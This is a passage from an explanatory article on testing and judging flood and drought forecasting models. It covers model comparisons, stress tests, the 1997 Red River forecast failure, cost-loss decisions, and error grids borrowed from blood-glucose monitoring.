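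They trained it on 1991–2003 and tested it on 2009–2018. At 2,831 gauges, its median hourly NSE was 0.683, compared with 0.461 for version 3.0 of the National Water Model and 0.359 for LSTM-TRoute, a system that combines LSTMs with a river-routing model. For floods at or above the 50-year level, they counted the peaks each model predicted to within 20% in size and three hours in time. The new model's count was 33% higher than the National Water Model's and 159% higher than LSTM-TRoute's. The comparison covers only floods that at least one of the models got right, so we can't tell from it how many floods all of them missed.

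LSTM-TRoute is a fairly weak example of a data-driven model. MTS-LSTM, which combines daily and hourly data, is a stronger one. These results are medians across 492 gauges, most of them on smaller rivers with little human influence. The biases are absolute values, so they do not show the direction of the error.

| Model | NSE | Bias, highest 2% of flows | Bias, lowest 30% of flows |
|---|---|---|---|
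| New hybrid | 0.710 | 13% | 51% |
| MTS-LSTM | 0.726 | 17% | 38% |
| National Water Model 3.0 | 0.545 | 17% | 43% |
| LSTM-TRoute | 0.457 | 38% | 67% |

MTS-LSTM has a slightly better NSE than the new hybrid but is clearly worse at predicting rare floods. For floods above the 100-year level, MTS-LSTM's median error was 59% in peak size and 5.5 hours in peak timing, compared with about 39% and 3 hours for the hybrid.

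This is a much clearer advantage for a hybrid than Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found. They suspected that their hybrid underestimated floods partly because all the water had to pass through slow stores. Yang and colleagues added a fast path for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it. This barely changed the NSE (0.706 without the path, 0.710 with it), but it reduced the errors in flood peaks at every return period. Hourly data also helped. For peaks above 1 mm per hour, the hourly model's median error was 36–42% lower than the daily version's.

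However, the comparison with MTS-LSTM is not entirely fair because the two models used different weather data, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from better rainfall estimates. Retraining MTS-LSTM on the same data would show whether it does. An error of 39% in the rarest floods is also large for a model that uses measured weather.

### Droughts and drawdowns deeper than the training data

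All three methods also work for low water, although researchers have used them much less for that purpose. To withhold droughts, the tester can rank the years by their lowest weekly average level, train on the wetter four-fifths and test on the rest. The buffers may have to be longer than for floods, because low groundwater can carry over from one year to the next. A drought that lasts three years should go into the test set whole.

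None of the studies above did this. Frame and colleagues report errors for low flows, but they did not choose any of their test years for drought, so we can learn little about unprecedented droughts from those errors.

A tester can stress-test the model by extending a real dry spell, removing the rain for another 30, 60 and 90 days. The predicted level should keep falling towards a physically sensible limit, such as the point where flow stops, and should never rise without a cause such as melting snow or a gate operation.

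*HydroTuring* includes an extreme version of this test, with two years of no rain at all. The released LSTM's predicted flow stayed close to 0.3 mm per day throughout. If a river's flow shrinks by 0.5% a day as the groundwater drains, 0.3 mm per day would fall to less than 0.01 mm per day over the two years. The team attributes the error to the network having learned a minimum flow from the rivers in its training data. Two rainless years are unrealistic for most rivers, but the same fault could make a model forecast that a drought has stopped getting worse when it hasn't. The problem isn't limited to neural networks, since nine of the 28 models given this test failed it.

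The calculated floor of an LSTM that predicts discharge is often below zero, so it doesn't limit realistic predictions. For water levels, the tester should compare the floor with the lowest level that could occur, such as the bed of the river or the bottom outlet of a reservoir. As with the ceiling, the model may stop responding well before its predictions reach the floor.

Wetlands and reservoirs can also behave differently once the water is lower than in any training year. While a marsh is flooded, losing 5 mm of water lowers the level by 5 mm. Below the ground, water fills only the pores of the soil, so if a fifth of the soil's volume can drain, the same loss lowers the level by 25 mm. A model trained only on flooded years may therefore forecast a level that is much too high, although evaporation also slows as the water sinks. A reservoir usually narrows towards the bottom, so its level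 also falls faster as it empties. The tester can check for this by plotting the daily fall against the level, and by comparing the lowest training level with the ground elevation or the shape of the reservoir.

People cause many of the deepest drawdowns, and most river models don't account for this. In another *HydroTuring* probe, the program removes 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years. Of the 27 models that took the probe, 20 did not respond and two accounted for only part of the water. If a town or a farm district pumps more in a drought than it did in the training years, a model that doesn't respond to withdrawals will forecast too much water, even with a perfect rain forecast.

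## Deciding whether a model is fit for use

In February 1997, the US National Weather Service issued an outlook that the Red River would peak at 49 feet that spring at East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In April the river reached 54.35 feet, and the flood drove most of the 60,000 people in East Grand Forks and neighbouring Grand Forks, North Dakota, out of their homes. According to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007), some residents spray-painted insults about the 49-foot outlook on their ruined houses. The National Weather Service put the damage in and around the two towns at about $3.6 billion.

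### How people read the 49 feet

The lower figure in the outlook assumed no more rain or snow, and the higher one, 49 feet, assumed normal amounts. *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's official review, shows that the river at East Grand Forks had equalled or exceeded that year's higher figure in 5 of the 11 years before 1997 for which there was an outlook. A town that prepared for exactly 49 feet therefore had a roughly even chance of being flooded.

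Few people understood it that way. Many took the two figures as the lowest and highest levels the river could reach. When the service later issued crest forecasts, some users treated them as maximums, others treated them as certain, and a third group allowed for an error of 2–10% of the crest, or 1 to 5 feet.

The service also repeated its forecast of 49 feet for weeks, which made it seem more certain than it was. Because 49 feet was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, which the city had survived, many residents felt ready for it.

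A blizzard on 5 and 6 April added a lot of snow, but the first crest forecast, on 14 April, was only 50 feet. The service then raised it in steps of 0.5 to 1 foot, reaching 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. Each time, the people building the emergency levees prepared to add "just one more foot", until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods.

The main problem was the rating curve, which the forecasters had to extend beyond the highest measured flow. They had some warning that the curve was unreliable. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, a discharge of 30,000 cubic feet per second had produced levels from 36 to 40 feet in the past. Even a perfect discharge forecast would have left a 4-foot range in the water level at that flow.

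The review recommended calculating probabilities from the record of past outlooks. By 2009, the outlook for Fargo, farther up the river, gave a 50% chance of the water reaching 38.6 feet (MPR News, *Forecasters project major Red River flooding*, 2009).

Daily river forecasts changed more slowly. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) describes them as single expected levels for the next four days. In past floods, they were off by up to several feet and tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times. We would expect some of this bias even from good forecasts, because Hoss looked at cases where a flood had occurred.

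### The cost-loss rule

An even chance of flooding may be acceptable to one user and reckless for another. The usual way to decide is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s. Suppose protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ if the flood comes. A user who does nothing loses $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of a flood. Protection is therefore worth paying for if

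$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

In the earlier storm example, the river had a 30% chance of peaking at 400 cm and flooding the town. A shop can put up a barrier for $1,000 and prevent $50,000 of damage. Its ratio of cost to damage is 0.02, which is below 0.3, so it should act. A factory can prevent the same damage only by stopping production, which costs $20,000. Its ratio is 0.4, so it should keep working. A point forecast of 260 cm, the conditional mean, would lead both to do nothing.

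The same costs can be used to compare models. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting heavy rain, gives the average expense per forecast as

$$E = \frac{(\text{hits} + \text{false alarms})\,C + \text{misses} \times L}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts. Suppose a test contains ten floods. Model G is reluctant to warn and model H warns often:

| | Model G | Model H | No forecast |
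|---|---|---|---|
| Floods forecast | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Total cost to the shop | $208,000 | $79,000 | $500,000 |
| Total cost to the factory | $360,000 | $630,000 | $500,000 |

H is much better for the shop, but the factory would do better with no forecast at all than with H.

The same comparison applies to low water. Suppose a barge company makes 100 trips in a dry season, and the river is below 150 cm on 30 of them. When the model forecasts low water, the company loads the barge lighter and loses $3,000 in freight. If a fully loaded barge meets low water, the company has to move cargo to a second vessel, which costs $20,000. Model J forecasts 28 of the 30 low-water trips and raises 20 false alarms. Model K forecasts 22 and raises 4. Over the season, lighter loads and cargo transfers cost the company $184,000 with J and $238,000 with K.

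A second company has a contract that makes each light load cost $8,000. It would pay $424,000 with J and $368,000 with K, so it should choose K. The two models cost the same when

$$\frac{C}{L} = \frac{\text{extra misses of K}}{\text{extra warnings of J}} = \frac{6}{22} = 0.27$$

Companies with a lower ratio should use J, and those with a higher one should use K. (All these costs are invented.)

The same happens with real forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with an AI model that issues point forecasts. For strong winds one day ahead, the ensemble was worth using for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, and the point forecast for ratios from 0.08 to 0.28. A user with a ratio of 0.05 would therefore gain only from the ensemble, and one with a ratio of 0.27 only from the point forecast. From the seventh day on, neither was worth using for strong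 winds.

The cost of acting on a severe weather warning is usually small relative to the loss it could prevent, with a ratio of around 0.01 to 0.2, according to *GenCast* (2023). At a ratio of 0.1, acting on warnings is worthwhile even if almost nine in ten are false. Many users of flood forecasts should therefore prefer a model that warns often, provided people keep responding to the warnings.

A service does not need to know every user's ratio if it publishes probabilities or quantiles. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that a user with a ratio of 0.1 should act when the 0.9 quantile is above the threshold. For low water, the first barge company, whose ratio is 0.15, should load less when the 0.15 quantile is below 150 cm.

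The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. If floods are 1.6 times as common as forecast, the actual chance of a flood is about 16% when the forecast is 10%, and a user with a ratio of 0.12 will do nothing when they should act. The rule also treats a barge that is 2 cm short of water the same as one that is 60 cm short.

### An official target for flood peaks

Forecasting services often set one accuracy target for all their users. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Service Level Specification for Flood Forecasting and Warning Services for Victoria* (2026) typically sets a target of 70% of numerical level forecasts within 30 or 60 cm of the observed level, with the limit specified for each gauge. For flood peaks, the limit is 30 cm at most river gauges with numerical forecasts and 20 cm on the coastal Gippsland Lakes.

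The Bureau also sets a minimum warning time. At Bairnsdale, for example, it aims to give at least nine hours' notice before the Mitchell River passes 5.6 metres, the level at which minor flooding begins. It reports on its performance every year, but cautions that it can't meet the targets in every flood or at every gauge. Forecasts of the peak are generally more accurate than those issued while a flood is still developing.

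A target like this is easy to understand and check, but a model can meet it and still forecast the most severe floods badly. Suppose a model forecasts seven moderate floods to within 30 cm and is 2 metres too low in three severe ones. It meets the 70% target, because the target sets no limit on the other 30% of errors. The NOAA criteria for coastal forecasts also limit how often large errors can occur. Ten floods are also too few to establish a pass rate.

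Combining results from several gauges can also hide a failure. In 1997, the outlooks for the Red River were within 1 to 2 feet of the crest at every forecast point except East Grand Forks. The error there was large, and the surrounding area suffered $3.6 billion of the roughly $4 billion in damage.

An error of 30 cm also matters more at some gauges than at others. At Docker Road Bridge in the Ovens River basin, minor flooding begins at 3.7 metres, moderate flooding at 3.95 and major flooding at 4.1. If the Bureau forecast a peak of 3.9 metres and the river reached 4.15, the forecast would meet the target but would have predicted a minor flood instead of a major one. At Jarrahmond on the Snowy River, the moderate and major levels are 1.5 metres apart, so an error of 30 cm is much less likely to change the class of flood.

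### Error grids for blood glucose

Diabetes researchers have a method for judging errors by their consequences. People with diabetes measure their blood glucose to decide whether to eat sugar or take insulin. If the true value is 200 mg/dL and the meter reads 215, the error makes little difference because both values are high. If the true value is 65 and the meter reads 80, the error is again 15 mg/dL, but the patient may not notice that their glucose is dangerously low.

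An error grid plots the measured value against the true one and divides the chart into zones by risk. Clarke and colleagues introduced the first widely used grid in 1987. As *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* explains, zone A contains readings within 20% of the true value, and zone B contains larger errors that would not lead to the wrong treatment. In zone C, the patient treats a problem that does not exist, in zone D they miss a real one, and in zone E they mistake high glucose for low or the reverse. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* (Torimoto and Okada, 2026) gives a reading of 80 for a true value of 65 as an example of zone D.

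In 2014, researchers replaced these fixed rules with a survey of 206 diabetes clinicians. Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton (2014), in *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis*, describe how it worked:

1. The clinicians considered four kinds of patient. Each clinician rated two of them.
2. They gave the range of glucose values that called for each of five actions, from emergency treatment for low glucose to emergency treatment for high glucose.
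3. They rated the risk of acting on the meter reading instead of the true value, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).
4. The researchers averaged the ratings for every pair of true and measured values. The differences between the four kinds of patient were small enough to use one grid for all of them.

Kovatchev and colleagues suggest that a meter is not accurate enough if 3.2% or more of its readings fall outside the no-risk zone. They also advise regulators to examine every reading in the two highest risk categories as a failure.

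The current version is the Diabetes Technology Society's grid, presented in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues, 2024). For this version, 89 experts simplified the borders of the 2014 grid into straight lines between five zones. The new grid covers both ordinary meters and continuous sensors, and a separate table rates errors in how fast glucose is changing. Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025) reports that a sensor that greatly exaggerates a rise gets a worse rating than one that greatly understates it. An exaggerated rise can lead a patient to take too much insulin.

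Even with a good grid, reporting only the share of readings in the safe zones can hide failures. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU...* has a typical result.

The study's model estimates glucose from sensors on the skin, and 99.1% of its estimates were in zones A and B. The other 0.9% were all in zone D, at very low and very high glucose values, for which it had little training data.

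Accuracy limits can also differ by range. Torimoto and Okada list the US rules for continuous glucose sensors, which set separate minimum pass rates for low, normal and high glucose levels. A flood service could set separate pass rates for minor, moderate and major floods.

### A grid for water levels

An equivalent for water levels would start from what people do at each level. Suppose a town switches to a reserve water supply when the river is below 100 cm, puts up flood barriers above 400 cm and evacuates houses above 500 cm. The numbers in this invented grid are risks from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme):

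| Observed level | Forecast below 100 cm | Forecast 100–400 cm | Forecast 400–500 cm | Forecast above 500 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 cm | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 100–400 cm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 400–500 cm | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 500 cm | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A forecast that is 20 cm too low has a risk of 0 if it predicts 230 cm and the river reaches 250 cm. The same error has a risk of 3 if the forecast is 490 cm and the river reaches 510 cm, because people stay in houses that flood.

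The sharp borders are a weakness, since an error of 2 cm can also raise the risk from 0 to 3. Averaging the judgments of many experts would smooth them, as it did for glucose.

The people affected would have to agree on whose decisions such a grid covers before anyone could use it. One grid was enough for four kinds of diabetes patient, but a town and a barge company need different grids. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* notes that no grid exists for newborns, so even in medicine the existing grids may misjudge the accuracy that some patients need.

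They would also have to agree on the lead time, because even an accurate forecast may be too late for an evacuation if it arrives two hours before a flood. They would have to choose who rates the risks, since residents, emergency managers and shipping companies may disagree about how bad a false alarm is. Finally, they would need to decide in advance how many high-risk errors make a model unfit for use.

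A grid shared by several gauges could use local warning stages instead of centimetres.

### A one-page report form

A standard form would make tests easier to compare. *Understanding the performance of flood forecasting models* reports that earlier studies of local flood models in Britain covered separate regions or groups of rivers and did not necessarily assess the models in the same way.

The completed form below covers forecasts made seven days ahead for the invented gauge in the error table. The thresholds, intervals, warning counts and worst cases are also invented.

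| | High water | Low water |
|---|---|---|
| User and decision | Town puts up flood barriers | Barges carry less |
| Threshold and origin | 4.2 m, 95th percentile for 1996–2020 | 1.5 m, 5th percentile for 1996–2020 |
| Test period | 2021–2025 | 2021–2025 |
| Separate events (days) | 7 (90) | 4 (96) |
| Mean error | −31 cm | +9 cm |
| MAE (95% interval) | 36 cm (22 to 51) | 11 cm (6 to 17) |
| Unsafe-side errors | 84% | 86% |
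| Events forecast | 5 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Upper 95% limit of the miss rate | 66% | 75% |
| False alarms | 3 | 1 |
| Clipped error compared with persistence (95% interval) | 21% lower (3 to 37% lower) | 8% lower (25% lower to 12% higher) |
| Worst case and cause | 142 cm too low, rain forecast too weak | 34 cm too high, unreported pumping |
| Verification data | Gauge; one peak estimated from flood marks, ±20 cm | Gauge; 12 days of filled values removed |
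| Never tested | Levels above 5.1 m, ice jams | Levels below 0.9 m, droughts longer than one summer |

The last row is easy to leave out because it contains no results. At East Grand Forks, it would have included every level above the 1979 record. After the flood, the National Weather Service (1998) recommended that its forecasting software give a clear warning whenever a forecast exceeds the top of the rating curve.

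Given these results, the town could use the model to put its crews on standby a week ahead, but it shouldn't treat a forecast of no flood as proof that the town is safe. The barge company has little reason to switch from persistence yet, because the test doesn't show that the model predicts low water better.
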